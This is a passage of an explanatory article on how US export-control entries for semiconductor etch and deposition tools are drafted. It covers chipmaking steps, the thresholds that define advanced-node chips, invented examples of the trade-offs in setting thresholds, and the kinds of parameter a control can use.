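# Writing the technical parameters that define controlled etch and deposition tools

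## What etch and deposition tools do, and what a control-list entry is

Etch tools and deposition tools are two of the main kinds of machine in a chip factory. An etch tool removes material from a wafer, the thin silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, and a deposition tool adds a thin film of material to it. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export certain advanced chipmaking machines to China, on the ground that the chips they make serve military modernisation, weapons design and artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, aims them at advanced chips and tries to spare ordinary commercial supply chains. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule that set up the present two tiers of tool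 controls, BIS concedes that calibrated controls "by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls". Much of that complexity is in the descriptions of machines on the Commerce Control List, the US list of items whose export can require a licence. A manufacturer must be able to tell from each description whether it covers a given machine, so drafting one takes some knowledge of how chips are made and how the list works.

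### Building a chip layer by layer

A factory builds a chip in layers, from the bottom up. For each layer, a deposition tool lays down a film. The factory coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive polymer, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, and an etch tool cuts the film where the resist is gone. The factory then strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next film. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, and the whole process takes many hundreds of steps, including cleaning, heating, polishing and measuring. Lithography determines where a feature goes, while etching and deposition determine how deep it is, how straight its walls are and what fills it.

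Wet etching uses a liquid to dissolve the exposed material. The liquid usually etches sideways about as fast as it etches downwards, which engineers call isotropic etching. An isotropic etch that cuts 100 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) into a film also removes roughly 100 nm under each edge of the resist, so wet etching is unsuitable for cutting narrow lines.

Dry etching uses a gas, which in most tools is a plasma. Radio-frequency power tears electrons off the molecules of a low-pressure gas and leaves a mixture of charged ions and radicals, which are reactive particles with an unpaired electron. An electric field drives the ions straight down onto the wafer, so the floor of a hole recedes much faster than its walls. Factories depend on this directional etching, called anisotropic etching, to make deep, straight-sided holes and trenches. A dry etch can also be isotropic, meaning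 that it proceeds in every direction, if the tool holds the ions back and lets only the radicals drift to the surface.

Every etch removes some of the material that must stay along with its target. Selectivity is the rate at which the etch removes the target divided by the rate at which it removes the other material. A tool that strips silicon germanium at 40 nm a minute and the neighbouring silicon at 0.8 nm a minute has a selectivity of 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50:1, so it removes 0.4 nm of silicon while clearing 20 nm of silicon germanium. Selectivity depends on the pair of materials and on the recipe, which is the stored sequence of gases, pressures, powers, temperatures and times that a tool runs. The same chamber may reach 50:1 on one pair and 5:1 on another.

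Aspect ratio is the depth of a hole or trench divided by its width. A hole 100 nm wide and 3,000 nm deep has an aspect ratio of 3,000 ÷ 100, or 30:1. (In the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's continuously updated online text, BIS gives the order as "depth: width" in one deposition paragraph but doesn't state it elsewhere.) The ratio increases as a hole fills. A 20 nm film on every surface inside that hole leaves an opening 60 nm wide and 2,980 nm deep, with a ratio close to 50:1, which is one reason filling a hole can be harder than cutting it.

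Factories lay down films in three main ways:

- Physical vapour deposition (PVD) carries solid material across a vacuum. In its commonest form, sputtering, an electric field slams ions into a block of the coating material, and the atoms they knock loose settle on the wafer. The atoms travel in fairly straight lines, so little of the film reaches the bottom of a deep hole.
- Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) feeds in gases that react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid film behind. The gas that carries the film's material is the precursor. A plasma can supply part of the energy for the reaction, which lets the wafer stay cooler.
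- Atomic layer deposition (ALD) splits the reaction into turns. A first gas sticks to the surface until no free sites remain, the tool flushes out the excess, and a second gas reacts with what stuck. Each cycle adds something like 0.1 nm, so a 5 nm film takes about 50 cycles. The method is slow, but the film comes out almost equally thick on the top, the walls and the floor of a narrow hole.

Many of these machines are clusters, in which a central robot passes wafers between several chambers without breaking the vacuum. A customer can order different chambers on the same frame.

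### Nodes, transistors and the advanced-node chip

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a "node", given as a length in nanometres. The number once tracked a real dimension on the chip, but now it is only a label, and one company's "5 nm" process may be denser than another's. This ambiguity is awkward in a legal text, so BIS ties its "16/14 nanometer node" to a figure in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast.

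The shape of the transistor is a firmer marker. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate turns the current through a channel on or off. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the surface of the wafer and the gate sits on top. As channels shrank, a gate on one side could no longer shut the current off properly. Chipmakers therefore moved to the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped over three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, each surrounded by the gate on all four sides. To make the sheets, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon germanium, then removes the silicon germanium. This step needs an isotropic etch, because ions flying straight down cannot reach under a sheet, and the etch must be very selective to leave the silicon sheets intact.

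Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, as they stood on 11 August 2026, a chip is an "advanced-node integrated circuit" if it meets any one of these tests:

- it is a logic chip (a processor, for example) with non-planar transistors, or one that a factory makes at the 16/14 nm node or below;
- it is a NAND chip, the flash memory that keeps data without power, with 128 layers or more;
- it is a DRAM chip, the working memory of a computer, with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

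A chip can meet one half of the logic test without meeting the other. Intel's 22 nm process used fins, so its chips meet the definition although 22 is more than 16. The NAND threshold is a number of layers because makers stack the memory cells vertically and etch holes down through the stack, and more layers mean deeper holes and a higher aspect ratio. A square DRAM cell of 0.0026 square micrometres would measure about 51 nm on a side, and a 16-gigabit die exceeds the density threshold if it is smaller than 80 square millimetres. Through-silicon vias are vertical metal connections through the body of a die, which makers use to stack memory dies.

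A chip can fall outside this definition without being "legacy" in US law. The CHIPS Act definition of legacy chips, which also appears in the eCFR, covers logic chips of the 28 nm generation or older. A planar logic chip at 22 nm is therefore neither legacy under that definition nor advanced under BIS's.

BIS wrote the advanced-node definition for its rules on jurisdiction, end users and end uses. The etch and deposition paragraphs of its strictest tool entry do not refer to it. A machine has no node of its own, so the drafter has to find features of the machine, or of the films and holes it makes, that are associated with advanced chips.

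### The parts of an entry

An entry is one numbered description on the Commerce Control List, identified by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The list has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each divided into five groups, lettered A to E. In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics, the B stands for test, inspection and production equipment, and the last digits distinguish the entry from others in the same group. Software is in group D and technology (in the sense of know-how) is in group E, so a tool in 3B001 has related entries in those groups for the programs that run it and the knowledge needed to build it.

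BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* sets out the order every entry follows: heading, licence requirements, licence exceptions, and list of items controlled. The heading can affect what needs a licence. For example, the 3B001 heading extends to "specially designed" components and accessories, so a part can need a licence on its own. Licence requirements may also differ between paragraphs of the same entry.

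The items are where the technical parameters live, and they nest. The address 3B001.c.1.c leads down through these levels, here without the figures:

- 3B001.c: etch equipment
  - c.1: equipment for dry etching
    - c.1.c: equipment for anisotropic dry etching that has all of the following:
      - c.1.c.1: a radio-frequency power source that can pulse its output
      - c.1.c.2: a gas valve that switches very quickly
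      - c.1.c.3: an electrostatic chuck, the plate that grips the wafer by electric force, with many separately adjustable temperature zones

To be controlled, a tool must meet the conditions at every level of the entry. At the lowest level, "all of the following" means the tool must meet every listed condition, so the paragraph doesn't cover a machine with the pulsed source and the fast valve but a simpler chuck. "Any of the following" means one condition is enough. For example, under 3B001.d.9, an ALD tool that carries wafers around on a rotating platform needs to meet only one of three conditions, all related to plasma. Adding a condition to an "all" list makes the paragraph cover fewer machines, while adding one to an "any" list makes it cover more. Drafters also combine the two phrases, as BIS did for some inspection tools in 3B993, where a machine must be able to detect defects below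 a certain size and must also have any one of four kinds of light or electron source.

BIS puts double quotation marks around terms defined in its central glossary and single quotation marks around terms defined within the entry, but a word without quotation marks may also have a glossary definition. Notes can narrow a paragraph's scope or confirm it. For example, a note under a cobalt deposition paragraph exempts tools that are not selective. Technical notes define a term or specify how to measure the quantity it names. The word "[Reserved]", as at 3B001.c.1.b, marks an empty paragraph kept so that the surrounding paragraphs retain their labels.

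The lettered paragraphs do not always match engineers' categories. Paragraph 3B001.d covers deposition, but epitaxy, which grows a film that continues the crystal beneath it, is in 3B001.a, so someone who checked only the deposition paragraph would miss an epitaxy tool. Equipment that reshapes the finest lithographic patterns by adding or removing material is in 3B001.r.

### Who classifies a tool, and what follows

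The exporter usually makes the first decision about an item's classification. Shipping Solutions, a vendor of export software, lists self-classification first among a company's options. An exporter who is unsure may ask BIS for a formal classification. The Code of Federal Regulations then requires the exporter to propose a classification and justify it by the technical parameters in the entry. If the exporter cannot settle on one, BIS asks for an explanation of the ambiguities that prevented it. BIS gives each of its decisions a tracking number, and according to a notice in the Federal Register (2010), no other US agency has authority to determine an item's ECCN. The first reader of an entry is therefore often an employee of the toolmaker, working from a specification sheet without an official involved.

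An exporter whose item meets an entry must check whether the destination, the buyer or the use requires a licence, and apply for one if so. The entry is not itself a ban. For most items, the exporter finds the reasons for control in the entry, such as national security or regional stability, and looks them up in a chart of countries that BIS maintains. The etch and deposition paragraphs of 3B001 instead name the destinations directly, as Macau and Country Group D:5. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Two dry-etch paragraphs, c.1.a and c.1.c, have a worldwide licence requirement, with an exception for certain destinations.

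Four entries matter for etch and deposition tools. BIS first put advanced chipmaking tools into an entry called 3B090 in October 2022, then moved them into 3B001 and 3B002 a year later. Its December 2024 rule created 3B993 and 3B994, with compliance required from 31 December 2024. Blank Rome (2024), another law firm, describes 3B993 as covering tools that BIS released from the stricter 3B001, and 3B994 as covering tools that can support advanced-node production but don't warrant 3B001's controls. The table shows the four entries as of 12 August 2026.

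| Entry | Role | Etch and deposition tools in it | When an export needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001 | First-tier list | Etch in .c, most deposition in .d | For all of China, Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5; worldwide for two dry-etch paragraphs |
| 3B993 | Second-tier list, for tools useful at both advanced and older nodes | Etch in .c, deposition in .d | For certain users and uses |
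| 3B994 | Second-tier list, for other tools that enable advanced-node production | None; it holds ion implanters and measuring equipment | For certain users and uses |
| 3B991 | Residual entry, for tools outside the other three | Older descriptions of plasma etch, CVD and sputtering tools | For a few destinations, on anti-terrorism grounds, unless an end-use or end-user control applies |

A later BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amended the same parts of the regulations in November 2026. But the changes that Morrison Foerster lists concern data centres, chips and chip designers, and do not affect the tool entries.

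BIS wrote the entries so that an exporter can check them in order, starting with 3B001. Paragraph 3B993.c.3 describes anisotropic dry-etch tools with the same three features as 3B001.c.1.c but looser thresholds, and it begins by excluding any tool that 3B001.c.1.c covers. The heading of 3B991 excludes everything in the other three entries. If a tool falls under BIS regulations but fits none of these four entries or any other on the list, it is classified as EAR99.

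## Deciding what to catch when one machine makes old and new chips

Chipmakers routinely switch machines between chips that BIS classes as older and chips it classes as advanced. In 2015 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, told investors it was converting 20 nm tools to 16 nm production, which let it spend less on new equipment. Today's advanced-node definition would cover the 16 nm chips because their transistors used fins, but not the 20 nm chips, whose transistors were planar. An entry that covered the tools after conversion would also have covered them before, unless the conversion changed a parameter used in the entry.

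Chipmakers still reuse tools from one node to the next. TSMC (2025) said on an earnings call that its 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm nodes have about 85% to 90% of their tools in common, and a year later TSMC (2026) was still converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm. A TSMC executive put the figure at 95% for the step from 10 nm to 7 nm, according to the news site DV Hardware. Creative Strategies, an analyst firm, gives a lower estimate in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* of 60% to 70% at the last major transition, and reports that the share is falling fast at the newest nodes because of gate-all-around transistors and wiring on the back of the wafer. The two companies may be counting different things, since a tenth of the tool types can account for a third of the spending.

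None of these figures isolates etch and deposition tools or covers the whole move from 28 nm to 7 nm, which TSMC made in four steps, through 20, 16 and 10 nm. If 90% of tools carried over at each step, regardless of age, about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would have lasted from 28 nm to 7 nm. This is a rough guide at best, but it fits the observation in Feng's *U.S. Government to Target 28nm Processes in Next Phase of Export Regulations* (2023) that some 28 nm equipment can also serve more advanced processes.

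### Why the hardware carries over

The light and lenses of a lithography machine limit the smallest feature it can print. Etch and deposition tools have no equivalent limit, and nothing in their hardware corresponds to a node such as 28 nm or 7 nm. An etch tool's plasma fills the chamber and etches every exposed spot on the wafer at once, and the pattern in the resist determines where those spots are. A deposition tool likewise coats the whole wafer. An ALD chamber makes a thinner film by running fewer cycles with the same valves and heater.

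The wafers are the same size as well. McGuire (2025), a former White House official, testified to Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that advanced factories use only 300 mm wafers and that most factories at 90 nm and below use them too.

Advanced chips also have coarse layers. The wires in the top layers of a 7 nm chip are many times wider than those in the bottom layers, and a tool that etches wiring on a 28 nm line can usually etch them. Some toolmakers sell equipment for these less demanding steps. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, a study of China's response to the controls, reports that the Chinese toolmaker AMEC offered etch equipment for non-critical steps at 5 nm, and for both non-critical and semi-critical steps at 28 nm.

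### The parts of a tool

The wafer-handling platform (the frame, robot and vacuum system that the chambers share) changes least from node to node. Moov, a used-equipment marketplace, lists a 2007 Endura II, a 300 mm deposition platform by the US toolmaker Applied Materials. Two of its nine chambers deposit aluminium, and two only heat the wafer to drive off moisture and gas.

Each process chamber is a vessel with its own pumps, and the other working parts attach to it. In an etch chamber, one power supply usually makes the plasma and a second, called the bias, pulls ions down onto the wafer. Valves and flow controllers deliver the gases. The chuck controls the wafer's temperature, because a spot warmer than its neighbours etches at a different rate. The recipe coordinates these parts.

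For a demanding step at 7 nm, a factory may need a pulsed power supply, because the pauses between pulses give by-products time to leave a narrow trench. It may also need faster valves for recipes that alternate between gases, and a chuck with more temperature zones to even out the etch between the wafer's centre and its edge. The recipe will almost certainly be different, but the factory can keep the frame, the robot and often the body of the chamber.

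Lam Research, another US toolmaker, has sold its Kiyo etch family through many nodes. Electronics360 (2025) dates the first Kiyo to 2004 and counts more than 30,000 Kiyo chambers in production. Lam Research's *Etching Machine delivers CD uniformity of 1 nm across wafer* (2008) announced a model with better control of wafer temperature. Its listed uses included high-k/metal gates, the gate construction of most 28 nm logic. Lam sold the improvements as upgrades that customers could fit in the field. Lam added fast gas switching and a variable bias to a later model, the Kiyo F, so that it could remove a few atomic layers at a time. The Kiyo F also had pulsed power by then, and Lam Research (2015) reported that every major memory maker had chosen it for critical etches, including steps in 3D NAND.

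BIS lists these same kinds of parts in 3B001.c.1.c: a pulsed source, a fast valve and a chuck with many zones. The drafters described the parts that toolmakers had changed, but not the frame.

Power supplies have kept changing. Lam's Akara, the successor to the Kiyo, has a new drive system whose plasma responds 100 times faster, according to a company statement in StorageNewsletter. Applied Materials has made a similar change to its Sym3 etch family. The company's *Centris Sym3 Y Etch* describes a model with a pulsed radio-frequency source. Its *Precision from the Bottom Up* describes the newer Sym3 Z, which uses voltage pulses that last microseconds, whereas the older radio-frequency pulses lasted milliseconds.

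Manufacturers update deposition families mainly by exchanging chambers. Applied Materials' *Endura CuBS RF XT PVD* describes an Endura for the "3x/2x" nodes (20 to 39 nm). One kind of sputtering chamber lines the trenches for copper wiring with a tantalum nitride barrier, and another adds a thin starting layer of copper. For 3 nm, Applied Materials (2021) combined seven technologies on an Endura, including ALD, CVD, sputtering and on-board measurement. A version for 2 nm, also sold as an Endura, adds a chamber for ruthenium. An entry that named the platform would therefore cover both the 28 nm and 2 nm machines.

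Sometimes an old type of tool needs only a new recipe to make newer chips. *Study of Silicon Nitride Inner Spacer Formation in Process of Gate-all-around Nano-Transistors* describes how to form the small insulating plugs that separate the gate from the rest of a gate-all-around transistor. The researchers used a new mixture of four gases in an inductively coupled plasma tool, an old and common type in which a coil drives the plasma. They etched silicon nitride more than 100 times faster than silicon and more than 80 times faster downwards than sideways. A survey of what mature tools do today can therefore understate what they could do with another recipe.

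### Tighter steps and new ones

Moving to a new node mostly means doing more of the same work to closer tolerances. The immersion lithography machines that pattern most fine layers can print features down to about 38 nm. To make finer features, a factory can print a line, coat its sides with a thin film, and etch away everything except the film, which leaves two narrow lines. Each round adds a deposition step and more etching steps. The finished line is as wide as the film is thick, so an error in deposition becomes an error in the transistor. Fuller writes that the etch market doubled as the frontier moved from 16/14 nm to 5 nm in logic and from 64 to 192 layers in NAND.

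Tolerances tighten because features shrink. Lam advertised that its 2008 Kiyo held line width to within 1 nm across the wafer. One nanometre is about 3% of a 30 nm line but 12.5% of an 8 nm fin.

Etching fins differs only in degree from a step that factories already used to make older chips. The OECD notes that the transistor has to change from planar to FinFET below 22 nm. But a fin is the silicon that remains between two trenches, and factories were etching trenches to isolate transistors long before they made fins. A fin etch has to be straighter and more uniform than an isolation etch.

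The deep holes in 3D NAND are a harder case. *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials* (2026) gives aspect ratios of 100 or more for holes through hundreds of layers. Radicals bounce between the walls and only about 1% reach the bottom, so the etch there depends mainly on ions, whereas in a shallow hole the balance between radicals and ions largely controls the reaction. But the share of radicals that reaches the bottom falls gradually, roughly in inverse proportion to the aspect ratio. Nothing changes abruptly at BIS's threshold of 128 layers, and a tool for 120 layers closely resembles one for 130.

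A few steps are new in kind, and the clearest example is removing silicon germanium from between the silicon sheets of a gate-all-around transistor. *State of the Art and Future Perspectives in Advanced CMOS Technology* identifies three selective etches used to make these devices, which shape the inner spacers, remove a placeholder gate and release the channels. Many 28 nm processes also remove a placeholder gate, but they have no counterpart to the other two etches.

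Releasing the channels requires care as well as selectivity. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Si Nanosheet Channel Release Process*, found that stress badly deformed the sheets when they removed the silicon germanium in one go, and proposed etching it in several stages. *A Comprehensive Study of NF3-Based Selective Etching Processes* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the same university, covers isotropic etching without plasma. An entry that covered only plasma tools would miss a machine that etches this way.

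The drafter has to name the operation and not just the material. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to analyse them, found silicon germanium in TSMC's 28 nm transistors. TSMC grows it in small cavities to strain the silicon. A control on "equipment for processing silicon germanium" would therefore cover 28 nm lines, but one on "equipment for removing silicon germanium while leaving silicon" would mostly exclude them.

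Filling very narrow contacts is the other clear case. A contact is a metal plug that connects a transistor to the wiring. Factories usually coat the hole with a liner before filling it with tungsten. The liner helps the tungsten stick and protects the material beneath, but it conducts poorly and can't get much thinner, so it takes up a growing share of the plug as contacts narrow, as BCC Research notes. If the liner is 4 nm thick, a round hole 40 nm wide has a tungsten core 32 nm across, which fills 64% of the cross-section. In a hole 16 nm wide, the core is 8 nm across and fills 25%.

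Toolmakers have responded with metals that need no liner and with films that grow on one material but not on its neighbor. Silicon Semiconductor's *Lam Research unveils 'most advanced' Conductor Etch Technology* mentions Lam's ALD tool for molybdenum, the first in production. Applied Materials estimated that, without a new approach, the resistance of the vertical connections in the wiring above the transistors would have risen tenfold between 7 nm and 3 nm. The company replaced an ALD film that coats every surface with a selective one that stays off the bottom of the hole, where it would block the current.

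Parameters built on these clean cases can separate the newest nodes from 28 nm very well, but they do little about 7 nm, which by McGuire's account was the best that China could make at scale in November 2025. *CMOS Scaling for the 5 nm Node and Beyond* places the change to gate-all-around below 3 nm, with fins as the main structure before that, so a 7 nm line has no silicon germanium to remove from between sheets. Chips at 7 nm also went into production with lined contacts. Between 16 nm and 7 nm, the drafter has to rely mostly on differences of degree.

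### The drafter's first pass

A drafter can begin by listing every etch and deposition step in an advanced process and marking the ones that no mature process contains. The drafter can then identify the physical property a tool needs for each marked step and check how many tools on mature lines already have it. The table applies this method to five steps, including three that also occur in mature processes, because the steps found only in advanced processes are too few to cover the range that BIS wants to control.

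| Step at advanced nodes | Counterpart on mature lines | Property it demands | How far mature tools share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching fins | Isolation trenches | Straight walls, uniform to about 1 nm | Widely, to looser tolerances |
| Growing silicon germanium | The same step at 28 nm | Clean crystal growth in small areas | Widely |
| Etching holes through 128 or more NAND layers | The same step in shorter stacks | Ions that stay straight and energetic in deep holes | More and more as stacks approach 128 layers |
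| Removing silicon germanium from between silicon sheets | None | Isotropic etching, highly selective to silicon | Rarely |
| Filling contacts without a liner | Filling with a liner | Metal that grows without a liner, or only where wanted | Rarely |

The distinguishing property for silicon germanium removal is selectivity, which BIS adopted in its own entry. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* lists what BIS added to the controls in October 2023, and much of it follows the same logic: etch tools for silicon germanium and 3D structures, cobalt deposition, and ALD for barriers and liners. The list also includes tools for growing silicon germanium, but 28 nm lines grow it too, so a description of those tools needs further conditions to separate tools for newer chips from tools for older ones.

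The last column is the hardest to fill in. A specification sheet lists what the maker chose to advertise, and possibly nobody has tested a 28 nm tool on a step that 28 nm chips don't need.

### An invented population of twelve tools

Suppose twelve models of etch tool are on the market and the drafter has settled on one parameter, the highest aspect ratio that each can etch in a standard test film. All the figures are invented. Seven models sell only to mature factories, and their limits are 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 45 and 55. Advanced factories rely on the other five, whose limits are 35, 50, 60, 70 and 90. The entry controls any tool whose limit is at or above a threshold.

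The drafter can make two kinds of error: missing an advanced tool, or catching a mature one.

| Threshold | Advanced tools missed | Mature tools caught | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 35 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 45 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 70 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 35 to 60 excludes the three mature tools but also misses two advanced ones. No threshold avoids every error, because any threshold low enough to catch the weakest advanced tool (35) also catches the strongest mature tool (55). An error-free threshold exists only if every advanced tool scores higher than every mature one. If the lowest advanced score had been 60, any threshold above 55 and up to 60 would have worked. Steps that are new in kind are so useful to a drafter because they can separate the two groups in this way.

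Thresholds of 50 and 60 both produce two errors, so the drafter has to say how bad each kind of error is. If M is the harm from missing an advanced tool and C is the harm from catching a mature one, the total harm is 3C at a threshold of 35, M + C at 50, and 2M at 60. So 35 is best if a miss is more than twice as harmful as a wrongful catch, 60 is best if a miss is less harmful than a wrongful catch, and 50 is best in between. The engineering data determine the three options, but choosing among them is a policy decision.

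The effects of a control depend on more than the number of models it catches. If five advanced models all do the same job and the control catches four, it achieves little, because a buyer can choose the fifth. If they do five different jobs and a factory needs them all, catching one may be enough to stop production, provided that no uncontrolled supplier sells a substitute. Among mature tools, catching one that sells 200 units a year generates far more licence applications than catching one that sells five.

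The example also simplifies the problem by sorting every tool into one group or the other. The machines that TSMC moved from 20 nm to 16 nm belonged in both. BIS has found some tools to be node-agnostic, meaning they are useful at both older and advanced nodes. For those tools, any threshold will either restrict equipment used for older chips or leave equipment that can make advanced chips uncontrolled.

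Some proposed and actual controls have been too narrow and others too broad. In its October 2022 lithography controls, BIS set a threshold of 45 nm for the smallest feature a machine could print, and a formula for calculating that size. Fuller explains that the formula gave 50 nm for immersion machines that can print 38 nm, so the control missed them. An anonymous person Fuller interviewed alleged that industry insiders had also written some etching standards so that they applied to no existing equipment. The allegation rests on that one interview, and other critics complained at the time that the rules were too broad.

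At the other end, McGuire wants the United States to control every tool that can process 300 mm wafers. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional investigation of toolmakers' sales to China, recommends the same. Advanced factories use only 300 mm wafers, so this threshold would catch every tool that handles their wafers, but it would also catch equipment for mature lines as old as 90 nm. BIS has tried to avoid disrupting ordinary commerce in this way, but McGuire counts the wider reach as a benefit because it would also slow China's growth in mature chips. On this view, C in the invented example is negative, and the best threshold is the lowest one available.

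## Choosing what to measure and the words that tie it to a machine

Once drafters know which step to control, they have to describe the machine using a parameter, such as a temperature or the aspect ratio of a hole, and a phrase that links the parameter to the machine, such as "designed for" or "capable of". The phrase can matter as much as the number. Two exporters with identical etch tools can reach opposite conclusions about whether the tools are controlled if one considers what the tool can do and the other considers what its maker built it for. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the US chip industry's trade body, warned BIS in comments on the October 2023 tool controls that reasonable parties can differ in interpreting the licence requirements.

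### Five kinds of parameter

The parameter closest to the purpose of a control is the result on the wafer, such as the aspect ratio of a finished hole, the selectivity of an etch, or the dielectric constant of an insulating film, which measures how much charge the film can store. A result parameter covers every machine that achieves the result, including designs nobody had thought of when BIS wrote the entry. BIS moved toward result parameters in December 2024, when it deleted a condition on the chamber's atmosphere from its epitaxy paragraph so that it would cover systems of similar performance "regardless of their architecture or configuration". It also dropped the vacuum level of the wafer-transfer chamber from two deposition paragraphs because that pressure varies from system to system. Result parameters can also separate factory machines from laboratory ones. BIS included a high etch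 rate and good uniformity in its paragraph on etching through-silicon vias because volume production needs both.

Results are hard to verify, however, because someone has to run the tool with the right gases on a patterned wafer, then cut the wafer and examine it under an electron microscope. The toolmaker and its customers can do this, but a customs officer can't do it with an idle machine in a crate. A new recipe can also change the result without leaving any trace on the hardware. Parameters based on results go out of date as fast as the chip industry advances, because holes that only the newest memory chips need today become ordinary.

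Hardware features are much easier to check. An inspector with a parts list can count power supplies or look for a rotating wafer platform while the machine is switched off. Other examples in the eCFR are electromagnets that guide ions towards the wafer and a "boat" that holds a vertical stack of wafers. Some features, such as how fast a valve switches, still need a live test. The main weakness is that a feature only stands in for the result. A rival can reach the same result with different parts, and a maker can leave a part out or fit it later. Hardware parameters also go out of date quickly, because toolmakers put a premium valve on their standard model a year later, and the entry then begins to cover mature tools.

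Process chemistry and conditions include the precursor, the plasma gas, the pressure and the temperature of the wafer. The maker's manuals show the range a tool supports, but only the factory knows which settings it uses. An idle machine gives a few clues, such as the rating of its heaters, but even the precursor source may be missing. BIS notes in one paragraph on molybdenum and ruthenium deposition that the source need not be part of the equipment, since a factory may keep toxic materials in a separate "sub-fab". Operators can change a temperature by typing in a number, while a new precursor may take months of chemistry work. Chemistry parameters become outdated whenever chemists find a better way to make the same film. In the molybdenum and ruthenium paragraph, BIS specified the precursor's temperature and left its type open, so the tool stays controlled if a factory replaces one hot precursor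 with another.

A drafter can also name the film or material, as BIS does with cobalt, ruthenium and several other metals. Toolmakers sell deposition equipment by material, so quotations and brochures usually show which material a tool is meant to deposit. Inspecting the machine may not, because an unused chamber contains no film. Switching metals is harder than changing a setting, and often requires new precursor plumbing and lengthy process development. A control based on a named material becomes outdated as advanced factories move to another metal and older factories adopt the controlled one.

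General traits, such as wafer size or automatic loading, are the easiest to verify. Anyone can measure a 300 mm chuck with a ruler, an owner can rarely change it cheaply, and the industry has kept that wafer size for more than two decades. But such traits don't distinguish advanced tools from mature ones well. They are more useful for narrowing an entry that other parameters define. For example, a note to one second-tier etch paragraph exempts equipment designed for wafers smaller than 300 mm.

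The residual entry, 3B991, contains outdated numbers. It still covers lithography equipment that can print patterns smaller than 2.5 micrometres, a limit more than 55 times as large as the 45 nm in 3B001. A note on mask-making equipment refers to what was commercially available before 1 January 1980. The plasma-etch paragraph covers single-wafer machines that load from cassette to cassette through a vacuum lock, as production etchers have done for decades. This does little harm because 3B991 requires a licence for only a few destinations, but if 3B001 became as outdated, ordinary mature tools would need a licence for the whole of China.

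### One tool described five ways

Suppose a drafter wants to catch an invented ALD machine that fills contacts 15 nm wide with molybdenum on 300 mm wafers. It heats a solid molybdenum chloride precursor to 150 °C, reacts it with hydrogen at 6 kilopascals (kPa), and has gas valves that switch in 80 milliseconds. Four other machines are on the market:

- a 300 mm CVD tool that fills the same narrow contacts with ruthenium, using a different kind of precursor;
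- a 300 mm ALD tool that deposits hafnium oxide in 28 nm transistors and has a similar heated cabinet and similar valves;
- a 300 mm CVD tool that fills wider contacts with tungsten on 28 nm chips;
- a 200 mm sputtering tool that deposits molybdenum electrodes in radio filters for phones.

The first of these is as advanced as the target. The other three serve mature production.

| Kind of parameter | Draft wording | Advanced tools caught | Mature tools caught |
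|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Equipment designed to fill holes less than 20 nm wide with metal, without voids | Molybdenum ALD, ruthenium CVD | None |
| Hardware | ALD equipment having a precursor cabinet heated above 100 °C and valves that switch in under 100 milliseconds | Molybdenum ALD | Hafnium oxide ALD |
| Process | Equipment designed to deposit metal by reacting a metal chloride with hydrogen above 5 kPa | Molybdenum ALD | None |
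| Material | Equipment designed to deposit molybdenum | Molybdenum ALD | Molybdenum sputtering |
| General trait | Deposition equipment designed for 300 mm wafers | Molybdenum ALD, ruthenium CVD | Hafnium oxide ALD, tungsten CVD |

The result version classifies every tool in this small market correctly, but an inspector can't confirm the result without running wafers. It would also become contentious if the owner of the tungsten tool found a recipe that filled 18 nm holes. The process version covers no mature tools, but the maker could avoid it by lowering the pressure or replacing the chloride.

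Combining parameters helps with some of these errors. If the drafter requires both the hardware and the material, the control no longer covers the hafnium oxide and sputtering tools, only the molybdenum ALD machine. It still misses the ruthenium tool, which needs its own paragraph. This is one reason a deposition list that names materials grows long.

BIS freely mixes these kinds of parameter. Paragraph 3B001.d.20 combines a hardware feature (electromagnets), a material (tungsten) and a result (the aspect ratio of the hole). A second-tier paragraph on furnaces that coat many wafers at once combines the film's composition, its dielectric constant, the size of the openings, the wafer temperature, the boat that holds the wafers, the number of gas injectors and the use of propene, a gas that supplies carbon. Each added condition makes the paragraph less likely to cover a tool it shouldn't, but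 also gives a maker one more feature to change to avoid the control.

### The formula for lithography

Lithography has a parameter that describes a result on the wafer but that anyone can calculate from a data sheet. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and the numerical aperture of its lens, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus:

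resolution = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The US text fixes k at 0.25 and sets the limit at 45 nm or less. Two machines that use the same 193 nm light fall on opposite sides of it:

- An immersion scanner, which prints through a layer of water, has an aperture of up to 1.35. Its resolution is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm, so it meets the condition.
- A dry scanner, which prints through air, has an aperture of up to 0.93. Its resolution is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 0.93, or about 52 nm, so it doesn't.

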